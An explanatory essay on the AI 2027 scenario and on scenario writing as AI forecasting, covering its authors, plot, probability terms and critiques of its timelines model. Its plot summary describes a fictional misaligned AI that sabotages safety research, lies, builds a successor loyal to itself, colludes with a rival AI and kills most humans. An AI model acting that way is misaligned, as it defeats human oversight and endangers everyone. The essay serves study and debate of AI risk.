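# Scott Alexander's "Introducing AI 2027" and scenario writing as a way to forecast AI

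## What the post announced and who wrote the scenario

*AI 2027* is a forecast of the development of artificial intelligence, written as a story. Forecasters call this kind of text a scenario, meaning a dated, connected account of one way the future could go. The story begins in mid-2025 and gives dates and figures for most of its events. In it, AI reaches superintelligence around the end of 2027, meaning that it is much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project, a new nonprofit, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. On the same day Scott Alexander, who had helped write it, introduced it on his blog Astral Codex Ten in a post titled *Introducing AI 2027*.

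### The forecast of 2021

Alexander opened with the record of the scenario's lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo. In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) had described the next five years of AI. He wrote the piece for a workshop and posted it on 6 August 2021 on LessWrong, a web forum where people worried about AI risk often debate. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that treated the first as settled, and so on for each later year. He complained that most storytellers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it. He conceded that he had to make up a good deal, and he expected actual events to diverge from his story quickly.

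In August 2021, hardly anyone outside research had talked to an AI, and ChatGPT was about fifteen months away (Alexander rounds this up to two years). Kokotajlo's scenario nonetheless has people paying for chatbots in 2022 because they are fun, and enormous hype in 2023. In its 2024, models write notes to themselves as they work and easily lose track of what they are doing. In its 2025, developers have stopped boasting about bigger models and instead let them run longer before they answer. The AI 2027 team credits him in particular with foreseeing chain of thought (a model writing out its intermediate reasoning), inference scaling (using more computing power when a model answers), sweeping export controls on AI chips, and training runs that cost $100 million.

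Alexander wrote of Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* that "He got it all right," but retracted this in the next line. Two events came sooner than Kokotajlo predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not 2024, and AI first beat humans at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in late 2022, not 2025. The rise in AI-generated propaganda, which the scenario discusses at length, did not happen. Kokotajlo also referred in passing to "Harris' election" in 2024, an error Alexander doesn't mention. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer assessed each prediction for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 of 35 totally correct. Outright misses were more common for 2024, at five of sixteen, than for 2022, at one of nine, or 2023, at one of ten.

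Kokotajlo had promised to continue the story past 2026, but he did not do so for almost four years. Alexander attributes the delay to Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI, which hired him about a year after the post and where he could say little in public about the future. Kokotajlo broke with the company in mid-2024, in a split that the New York Times covered, and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel. In a later note under the 2021 post, he gave a different reason for stopping at 2026. He had an unfinished draft of 2027 in which AI takes over, but he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about and wanted to put the rest online first.

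### Who did what

In his post, Alexander, who had volunteered part-time since October 2024, disclaims credit for the forecast and for most of the writing and publicity. On the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, the team credits the content of *AI 2027* to Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. They add that Alexander rewrote it to make it livelier, so "the fun parts" are his and "the boring parts" are theirs. Readers often mistake the scenario for mainly Alexander's work because he was the group's celebrity and his name is second on the title page of the printable version.

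Lifland gave a fuller chronology in August 2026 in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Lifland, a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative, wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen, who had founded the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, joined around the middle of that year. Kokotajlo supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative, though all three worked on nearly everything. Towards the end, Lifland concentrated on forecasting when and how fast AI would advance, and Larsen did a lot of the drafting. Dean, a Harvard student with a focus on AI hardware, worked part-time on the forecasts for computing power and security and helped with the matching parts of the story.

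Alexander spent substantially less time on the project than any of them. He rewrote a few drafts, including the final one, so that people would want to read them, and Lifland thinks this was probably a very large part of why the scenario succeeded.

The team wrote the scenario much as Kokotajlo had written his in 2021. They wrote the first period, then the next, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the result and started over. They also drew on comments from over 100 people and on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are four-hour simulations for 8 to 14 participants. Each exercise starts in the scenario's April 2027, just after an American company has built an AI that can take over its coding and China has stolen a copy. No two exercises go the same way from there. Sometimes the governments never realize what is happening and the leading company ends up with the power. Sometimes China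 invades Taiwan, and a few exercises have ended in a third world war.

### The plot

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) invented a leading American company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and a Chinese rival, DeepCent. In the scenario, the AI agents of 2025, programs that carry out tasks on their own, do everyday errands poorly but begin to change programming. OpenBrain focuses its models on AI research, and by early 2026 it makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without them.

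In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of OpenBrain's model Agent-2, the file of numbers needed to run it, and the race between the two countries tightens. In March OpenBrain develops Agent-3, a superhuman coder, meaning an AI that does the company's coding work better, faster and more cheaply than its best human coders. AI then speeds up AI research, causing a rapid rise in AI ability known as an intelligence explosion. OpenBrain's algorithmic progress runs at 4 times its unaided speed in March, 10 times in June and about 50 times in September, when Agent-4 surpasses every human at AI research. Agent-4 is also misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers tried to give it, and it sabotages some of the research that could expose this. The safety team finds suggestive evidence but no proof. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times, and the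 government sets up a joint committee with OpenBrain's leadership. The committee must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is two months behind, and the reader chooses which decision to follow.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and not to the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to officials and executives, and the United States and China fill special economic zones with robot factories. In 2029 the two countries' AIs negotiate a peace treaty that is secretly a deal between the AIs themselves. In mid-2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

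In the "slowdown" ending, the vote goes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, who catch separate copies of Agent-4 telling contradictory lies and get it shut down. They then build a new line of models, Safer-1 to Safer-4, the first of which reasons in plain English that humans can read. The President forces the trailing American companies to sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world's supply from 20% to 50% and lets it regain the lead. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, this time on the side of its makers. A treaty with China follows, then a bloodless coup there in 2030, a world government under American control, and the settlement of the solar system. The ending is happy except that a committee of ten to twenty executives and officials controls the AIs. Alexander calls rule by such a group "technofeudalism".

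### Why there are two endings

The team wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them. They then went back to the vote and wrote the alternative, because they also wanted to depict a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. Lifland told AXRP that it seemed valuable to assume success and ask what it would look like and which decisions would separate it from failure. He also mentioned a concern that, with a single ending, readers might have thought the team was surer of doom than it was.

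The slowdown ending is a narrow escape, which the team did not plan. For a while they tried to write a version with a wide safety margin, which would still end well if two or three months proved too short to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. But a long pause required geopolitical assumptions, above all about the race with China, that they found very hard to make believable. In the published ending, OpenBrain therefore has a lead of only a few months to use and gets lucky, without being able to be confident that its fixes have worked.

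The authors think slowing down was the better vote, but they reject many of the characters' choices in both endings and don't recommend either as a plan. In July 2026, they recommended delaying superintelligence to 2040, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

### How the website presents it

The story is divided into dated sections, each covering a few months in 2025 and 2026 and a single month in 2027. A panel beside the text shows figures about the world at that point in the story and updates as the reader scrolls. A chart at the end of 2026 shows OpenBrain with $35 billion in revenue for the year and AI using 2.5% of American power capacity.

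Footnotes and expandable boxes contain the technical details. According to the box on the theft of Agent-2, for instance, thieves could take about 4% of the model file from each of some 25 servers and finish in under two hours. Another box, placed where the scenario reaches 2027, explains that the story up to that point relies on extrapolated trends and that later events are much less predictable.

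Five research supplements support the story, though they shaped the plot to different degrees. They cover computing power, timelines (when a superhuman coder arrives), takeoff (how fast AI advances from there), AI goals and security. According to Lifland, the team finished much of the computing forecast early and used it directly in the story. For the AI's goals, they listed hypotheses and gave Agent-4 the one they thought most likely. Most of the work on timelines and takeoff came later. It influenced the spacing of the milestones, but moving the whole story by a year would have required a lot of rewriting, so those two supplements mainly give the reasoning behind dates the team had already chosen.

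### Mode, median and percentile

Alexander gave his post the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The complication is that a forecaster who is unsure of a date has several honest ways to name a single year. Suppose that someone spreads their belief about the arrival of some kind of AI as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
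| 2027 | 20% | 25% |
| 2028 | 15% | 40% |
| 2029 | 12% | 52% |
| 2030 | 8% | 60% |
| 2031 to 2040 | 25% (2.5% a year) | 85% |
| After 2040, or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year. Here it is 2027, even though this forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that the AI will arrive in another year or never. The median is the year by which the AI is as likely as not to have arrived. Here it is 2029, when the running total of the probabilities passes 50%. The median is later than the mode because the AI cannot arrive much before 2027 but could arrive decades after.

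If all possible outcomes are ordered from slowest to fastest, the 80th percentile is the outcome faster than 80% of the others. In the table, that point also falls in 2027, because 75% of the probability lies in later years or never, and only 5% in earlier years. The same year can therefore be a forecaster's best single guess and also much earlier than they expect.

When the AI 2027 project began, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion was 2027, but by publication it had slipped to 2028. The team kept the scenario's 2027 date because that was still his modal year and also, Alexander admitted, "because it would be annoying to change". The other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander therefore suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, faster than the team's median but not something they felt safe ruling out. Many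 people still took the title as a plain prediction, and in November 2025 the team added a note near the top of the website saying that 2027 had been their modal year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later.

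## Why the authors told one detailed story instead of giving a table of probabilities

The AI Futures Project did publish tables of probabilities, but it put them in the research supplements and the story on the front page. In *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (2025), a Lawfare podcast interview by the law scholar Kevin Frazier, Kokotajlo said that plenty had been written about when advanced AI might arrive and what governments should do about it, but he had not found a concrete account of how it was all supposed to happen. He meant the scenario to complement forecasts, bets and trend extrapolation, which he wanted people to keep producing.

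### What the authors claimed

The authors were more confident in some parts of the story than others. Lifland told AXRP that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. On the largest questions (the timing, whether the AIs turn out misaligned, how far the government gets involved), they tried to write what they thought most likely. For more specific details, they often had to pick one possibility out of many. Lifland recalled giving the goals they chose for the misaligned AIs a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, since any specific guess about an AI's goals is unlikely to be right. The pace of 2027, when AI goes from mostly doing a research engineer's job to beating all humans at everything, was roughly the authors' median estimate, but they wrote in *AI 2027* that this stretch could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster.

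In *Timelines Forecast*, the supplement on timing, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a superhuman coder. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. In the story, an AI company first has one in March 2027.

| Forecaster | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
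| FutureSearch (three people combined) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

Each interval leaves a 10% chance of an earlier date and a 10% chance of a later one. The team uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Alexander's phrase "80th percentile fast scenario" fits Lifland's numbers well, because 2027 falls between his 10th percentile and his median.

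### One story, a distribution or a set of stories

Each row of the table summarizes a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible date but does not describe who does what along the way. A scenario describes those events but follows only one path, and readers cannot tell from the story alone how likely the other paths are.

Planners often write several contrasting scenarios and test their decisions against all of them, as the oil company Shell has done since the 1970s. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, does this for AI policy in *The future of AI*, which has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios range from a plateau, in which AI hits technical limits and settles into narrow uses, to an intelligence explosion. They differ mainly in whether AI automates AI research and whether one developer dominates.

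To construct its five scenarios, the Centre for Future Generations listed 25 factors that could shape AI's course and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, which allow 512 combinations of answers. Its staff removed combinations that seemed inconsistent, such as a US–China arms race without AI that speeds up research, and grouped the rest into types. They also dropped the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse because they judged misuse more relevant to policymakers, though they did not think the combination unlikely. A reader therefore cannot assign each scenario a 20% chance, or any other chance.

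The centre calls its five scenarios "not predictive", while *AI 2027* says "Our goal is predictive accuracy." If AI plateaus, *AI 2027* will have been wrong, whereas one of the centre's scenarios covers that outcome. Kokotajlo told Frazier that with infinite time the team would have portrayed a spread of futures. It had limited resources, so it wrote two that split at a single point.

### Writing it out exposes gaps

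One of Kokotajlo's arguments for detail is that people don't notice how vague their views are until they try to write them down. He told Frazier that many people, himself included, had found by doing this that their expectations were inconsistent. Lifland described an earlier exercise of this kind in *Scenario forecasting workshop materials and learnings*. Participants wrote a five-stage story from the present to superintelligence, then revised it in groups of three. Nearly all of the 23 survey respondents called it a good use of their time, and they generally got more from the writing than from the discussion. According to Kokotajlo, several people at such exercises shortened their timelines after they wrote out the advances they expected soon, left a 15-year gap before superintelligence, and could not think what would take that long.

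The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* gives an example from the team's own work. While drafting a later scenario, the team had the United States and China agree to pause before either built a superhuman coder. They then realized that a robust agreement would need ways to verify compliance, and that much of the technology for this did not exist. They added a crash program to develop it and also changed their policy priorities.

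But timelines might also shorten because storytelling distorts judgment. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, reported experiments on this in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts on Canada and Japan for the probabilities of several possible futures, only one of which could happen, and had them work through stories of how each might come about. The stories raised the probabilities so much that they added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger in Tetlock's "foxes", the experts who draw on many ideas and usually forecast better, than in his "hedgehogs", who rely on one big idea. Kokotajlo's anecdotes therefore fit two explanations, since a workshop participant who gives up on the 15-year gap may have corrected a mistake or may have been misled by the story.

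The AI Futures Project warns in its post that a scenario writer can grow more confident while still confused about the parts they glossed over, and that people rate events they can easily imagine as more likely. The team argues that abstract arguments leave even more confusion in place, and that outside reviewers can find some of what remains. But finding a gap in the story doesn't correct an inflated probability. To correct it, a forecaster would have to write the rival stories with equal care and then give all the stories probabilities that add up to 100%. The team does say it wants to write many scenarios with different starting conditions.

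### Specifics draw specific disagreement

If one person's median forecast is 2028 and another's is 2045, the numbers don't show which developments they disagree about. Alexander said he wanted the scenario to be concrete enough that people would call it totally wrong and write their own. Lunt, a programmer, quoted that remark in *My AI Predictions for 2027* and responded with his own predictions. He expects today's language models to plateau. He predicts that by the end of 2027, AI research will not be fully automated, models will still reason in readable text, and no Chinese spies will have stolen a model's weights. Anyone will be able to check those predictions against the scenario.

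Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the claims made for current AI, complained that the scenario lacks probabilities for its events. Without them, a reader can't tell whether the authors thought the theft of Agent-2 was 90% likely or 15% likely, so can't judge how much it should count against them if no theft occurs. The team concedes much of this. They write that it is awkward to put "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" into a story, and that a story doesn't mark which details the outcome depends on. They point to the footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements as a remedy. These help most with dates and speeds, and much less with events such as a 6–4 committee vote or a leak to the New York Times.

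The team also invited skeptics to bet. In a blog post on the reactions to *AI 2027*, they reported that most of the offers amounted to bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. They asked instead for conditional bets, such as "if there is an intelligence explosion by then, X will happen". Such bets would supply some of the probabilities Marcus found missing.

### A path makes an early date imaginable

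The heads of AI companies had been predicting AGI within a few years. Alexander said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, that people think this is crazy because the chatbot in front of them does little more than a Google search. A month-by-month account fills in the steps between that chatbot and AGI. In *Introducing AI 2027*, he hoped it would make a three-to-five-year timeline "feel plausible", or at least get people to say specifically why they disagreed.

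A story can feel plausible without being probable. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen, so every added detail lowers a story's probability or, at best, leaves it unchanged. If a story has ten steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole story has a probability of about 11%. Yet people often find a story more convincing when it has more detail, an error that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the conjunction fallacy.

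In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described testing whether added detail can make a forecast seem more likely. Their subjects were 115 people at a 1982 forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two superpowers would suspend relations. The second outcome is included in the first, so it can't be more likely, but the forecasters gave it an average of 0.47%, against 0.14% for the suspension alone. The invasion gave them a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to believe in.

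Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, agreed with his AXRP interviewer, Daniel Filan, that many of its concrete details are unlikely, and that whatever happens will include many unlikely details. The improbability of the exact story is therefore little evidence about whether superhuman AI will arrive by 2028, since it could arrive in many other ways.

Readers who dismissed early dates because they could not imagine how AI could develop that fast can reasonably raise their estimate of their probability after reading a coherent story. But details such as how the committee voted should not make readers more confident if they already accepted that a route exists. The experiment suggests that many will become more confident anyway, since even professional forecasters made the same mistake.

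### Stories reach more people

Lifland also told AXRP that a scenario feels more urgent and real than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish reading it. But it is the wrong format for some readers. The AI Futures Project notes that a busy policymaker can take in a list of principles at a glance, while a story takes longer to read.

Lunt objects that the detail makes the authors seem more certain than they are. He imagines saying that he is highly uncertain about when he will die, but estimates that it will happen on Thursday, 5 January 2073, at three seconds past 4:18 pm. People would think he was surer than he had said. He grants that the authors admit their uncertainty, but thinks the story's charts and supplements leave a much stronger impression than the admission does.

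*AI 2027* complains in its foreword that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and argues that concrete predictions let people judge years later who was right. That is a good reason to be specific, but it doesn't solve Lunt's problem, which is about what people take away from the story before then.

### Why a smooth story runs fast

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who largely agrees with the authors about the danger, thinks the scenario is "unrealistically smooth". In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, he attributes this to repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. Anyone who plans a renovation that way commits the planning fallacy, underestimating how long the work will take because the plan leaves no room for mishaps. Real events include surprises, such as a superpower attacking its neighbor or a crucial chief executive turning out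 to be a criminal. Some surprises speed AI up, but Harms argues that others can slow it down more.

The team made the same point in reply to Yitzi, a reader who wrote an alternative timeline. In it, a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest push the intelligence explosion into the next decade. Suppose that each of these has a 30% chance of happening. A writer who always chooses the likelier option will leave out all three. But if they are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%, so there is a 66% chance that at least one occurs. (A war over Taiwan could well cause a market crash, and if the shocks tend to come together, the figure is lower.)

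Suppose AI arrives in 2027 if nothing goes wrong, and that a crash delays it by one year, unrest by two and a war by four. These delays are invented to show how such events affect the date.

| Shocks that occur | Probability | Year of arrival | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 2027 | 34.3% |
| Crash | 14.7% | 2028 | 49.0% |
| Unrest | 14.7% | 2029 | 63.7% |
| Crash and unrest | 6.3% | 2030 | 70.0% |
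| War | 14.7% | 2031 | 84.7% |
| Crash and war | 6.3% | 2032 | 91.0% |
| Unrest and war | 6.3% | 2033 | 97.3% |
| All three | 2.7% | 2034 | 100% |

The mode is 2027, more than twice as likely as any other year. The median is 2029 because the delays spread all of the remaining 66% over later years. Harms found the same shape on the prediction sites Metaculus and Manifold, where the forecasts for AGI peaked around the end of 2027 but had medians in 2031.

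The most likely year also depends on how long the delays are. If each shock caused a delay of exactly one year, the most likely year would be 2028, at 44%, because any of the three shocks could be the one that occurs. So a story in which the most likely thing happens at every step can end in a year that isn't the most likely one. The authors had separate evidence for 2027, which was among the most likely years in all of their statistical models. But the published forecast assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption of supply chains. Lifland's versions of the two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, and he set his own median at 2030, partly because the models might be missing something.

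Lifland made a related point to AXRP about strange events. If something very odd has a 3% chance of happening each month, the best guess for any single month is that it won't. But over the 33 months from the story's publication to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is 63% (1 − 0.97³³), and a story that always takes the best guess has none. The team tried to avoid this, but Lifland thinks they probably did not go far enough and that "maybe we should have sampled more crazy things happening". He added that each such event gives critics a very unlikely event to point at. Harms similarly says that a couple of weird events would make the scenario's weirdness more realistic but its particulars less so.

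### The title

Harms expected people to look back on the scenario as too fast, because some unlikely event would have happened. He wished the authors had warned of this more visibly than in places such as the first footnote. A commenter on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* quoted that footnote, which says that the scenario "depicts something like our mode", a caveat the scenario's title doesn't include.

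Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risk of AI takeover, thought the title attracted attention in the short term but would hurt credibility once 2027 came. Kokotajlo answered that the team would probably have chosen another if Yudkowsky had complained before the launch. In the team's survey on the name, Kokotajlo had ranked "What 2027 Looks Like" first, "Crunchtime 2027" second and "What Superintelligence Looks Like" third. In hindsight he thought only the third would have been better, though its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, still included the year. Others defended the title. One argued that nobody would mind the name if AI had visibly transformed the world by the end of 2027, and that "AI 2029" would not have helped if it hadn't.

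Another critic found it a little disingenuous to choose the single most likely year when the authors' medians were later. A defender replied that any year between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles is fine if the authors are open about it. By that standard, 2027 was a fair choice for Kokotajlo, whose view the scenario was ultimately supposed to represent, but it would have been doubtful for the FutureSearch forecasters, who put it around their 10th percentile. The authors did explain what the year meant, but in a footnote, which far fewer people see than the title.

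### The headlines of January 2026

At the end of December 2025 the team published a new forecasting model, and in January several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had changed his mind. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from the Guardian, began by saying that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

Lifland responded with *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. He objected that some of the articles implied the team had been confident about 2027, and that several compared the old modal year with a new median. Some also attributed the default date on the model's website to Kokotajlo, though it came from Lifland's settings. The team wrote to each publication's contact address, and the only one that replied denied that anything was wrong.

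Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, about two and a half years later if 2028 means the middle of that year. Counting from the middle of 2027 instead made the change look a year bigger. The newspapers were right that he now expected AGI later than he had in April, but wrong about how much later and about how sure he had been before. Lifland conceded that the comparison was "tricky", because the team had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently.

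## The numbers behind the date, and how events have compared

The timelines supplement estimated the arrival of a superhuman coder with two statistical models. Both rely on measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then tests AIs on them. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes with an 80% success rate. An AI with a horizon of 15 minutes succeeds four times in five on tasks that take a human 15 minutes, however long the AI takes.

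### A curve that reaches infinity

The simpler model projects the growth of the time horizon until it is long enough for a superhuman coder. Jurkovic set that threshold at a month and a half of human work, and Lifland set it at ten years. Each gave about 40% probability to exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same amount of time, and about 40% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

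The central values were a starting horizon H₀ of 15 minutes and a first doubling time T₀ of 4.5 months. In the superexponential case, the second doubling takes 4.05 months, the third 3.65, and so on. If a is the reduction (0.1 here), the first n doublings take

T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

months. Solving this for n and doubling H₀ that many times gives the horizon after t months:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

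| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 24 | about 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | about 9,900 hours | 64 hours |
| 45 | infinite | 256 hours |

Because each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, infinitely many doublings fit into T₀/a = 45 months, where T₀ is the first doubling time and a is the 10% reduction. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at 45 months. The simulation stops earlier, at the forecaster's threshold, but the 45-month limit still largely determines the date.

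In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model, aimed mainly at this curve. The limit T₀/a doesn't contain H₀, so it hardly matters how capable AI is at the start. Starting from a horizon of 15 minutes, the curve reaches Lifland's ten-year threshold (at 2,000 working hours a year) in about 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter, it takes about 45 months. With a constant doubling time, the shorter starting horizon would add more than 13 years.

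Peter Johnson, another critic, tried the 15-nanosecond start in the authors' simulation. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many simulated runs use the exponential curve, where a low start causes a long delay.

The reduction a, by contrast, strongly affects the limit, which is 90 months when a is 5% and 30 months when a is 15%. The April model nevertheless fixed a at 10% in every run.

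The authors expected superexponential growth partly because they thought the extra skills needed to go from week-long to year-long tasks might be about half as hard to acquire as those between an hour and a week. They also cited METR's data, which showed a doubling time of 3.5 months for 2024 and 2025, against 7 months for the whole period since 2019. titotal replied that the recent speedup rested on few data points and might be a one-time gain from training AIs to act as agents. Even if the speedup lasted, growth could still be exponential, at a faster rate. The authors also argued that companies now release models sooner after training them. But this makes progress between releases look faster than it is, which weakens the case for acceleration, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

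### Eleven data points

METR had only 11 data points, and many curves pass close to them. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched the data almost equally well. One was AI 2027's superexponential curve without its other adjustments, which gives an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other gives a horizon of a few months at that date. The time-horizon model in the actual simulation had about nine parameters, and a model that flexible can fit 11 points well even if it is wrong, so a good match is weak evidence for it.

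One of those other adjustments accounted for AI's own contribution to research, which speeds up progress along whichever curve a run uses, so even the "exponential" runs grow faster than exponentially. As a check, titotal ran this part of the model backwards. The result implied that AI progress in early 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

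The authors preferred their second model, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning engineering. It then adds time for the time horizon to lengthen and for AI to gain abilities the benchmark leaves out, such as handling large codebases. In the supplement, they fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores, which gave an 80% interval of early 2026 to early 2027 for the starting date. But titotal found that the simulation didn't use this result. It used a range entered by each forecaster, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed these ranges and promised to make the write-up clearer.

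A graph in one of the scenario's expandable boxes had several faults. It put the latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15, and it left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which would have made the fit look worse. The caption gave the reduction per doubling as 15%. More importantly, neither statistical model had produced the curve. Lifland said it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast, but Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted newer AIs on versions of it and offered the match as weak evidence for the scenario. Lifland then plotted actual simulation runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, and agreed that the published curve did not represent them.

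### What the authors conceded, and how much depended on the model

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding the mistakes, but still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. They defended their model by saying that they knew of no better published forecast, which they regretted, and they challenged critics to produce one. At first they expected the corrections to have little effect on their median, but Lifland later edited the reply to say that the effect might be significant.

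The AI Futures Project's record of its members' forecasts shows that Lifland moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. The record also shows that the model had influenced both Lifland and Kokotajlo before publication. Early versions helped move Lifland's median earlier, from 2035 to 2032, while Kokotajlo gave the benchmarks-and-gaps argument as the main reason he moved from 2027 to 2028.

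The story depended much less on the model, since the team had chosen the story's dates before doing most of the timelines work. In a comment on *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo wrote that METR's trend "wasn't causally relevant to our timelines". So titotal's critique removes much of the statistical support for the date but does not affect the judgment that produced it. Readers who trusted the date because a simulation seemed to support it had more reason to change their minds than Kokotajlo did.

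In December 2025, the team replaced both models with a new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new model, which put full coding automation three to five years later than the old ones had. The team bases its overall forecasts on intuition as well as modelling, and considers intuition unavoidable in this field.

### How to score a story

AI 2027 doesn't give probabilities for the events in its story, so readers can't score it the usual way, by comparing probabilities with outcomes. But it gives dated values for many quantities, so readers can compare the pace of real progress with the pace in the scenario.

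The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) sets out a four-step method for comparing a scenario with events and updating it. First, a forecaster writes a detailed, concrete trajectory. Second, they wait. Third, they check whether events are roughly following the trajectory and, if so, estimate how fast events are moving relative to the story. Fourth, they speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. A pace of 1 means events are on schedule, and 0.5 means they are moving half as fast.

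In February 2026, the team put the overall pace at about 65%. Some of the comparisons behind it were these:

| Measure | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 (OpenAI) |

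The best SWE-bench score was 72% when the scenario was written, so it rose only about a fifth as much as predicted. OpenAI's valuation started at $300 billion and took six months to grow as much as the scenario predicted for two months.

Whether time horizons have kept pace with the scenario depends on whether the faulty graph is used as the baseline. The 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace when compared with a typical simulation run that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027, but at 0.66 times when compared with the curve the team had actually published.

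R&D uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up research, was far behind, mainly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. It now thought uplift at the end of the year was about what it had originally assumed for the start. Computing power was mostly on pace, although the team doubted that any company had yet done a training run substantially larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025.

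The 65% is an average across categories of prediction. The team sensibly chose this method because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power, and it didn't want that subject to dominate. The choice also made the scenario look worse, since averaging the 15 predictions individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The team judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. AI agents did appear in mid-2025, struggled to find wide use as personal assistants, and did much better in programming. One doubtful case was the prediction that models in ordinary use would no longer misbehave as badly as some had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had prompted it. The team counted the prediction about the size of the leading company's lead as a miss.

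### Other forecasters made similar errors

The AI 2025 forecasting survey asked participants to predict many of the same things, which helps show which of the scenario's errors other forecasters shared. Participants expected a SWE-bench score of 88% by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by a factor of about two. The scenario also overestimated the SWE-bench score and underestimated revenue, though its revenue figure was much closer.

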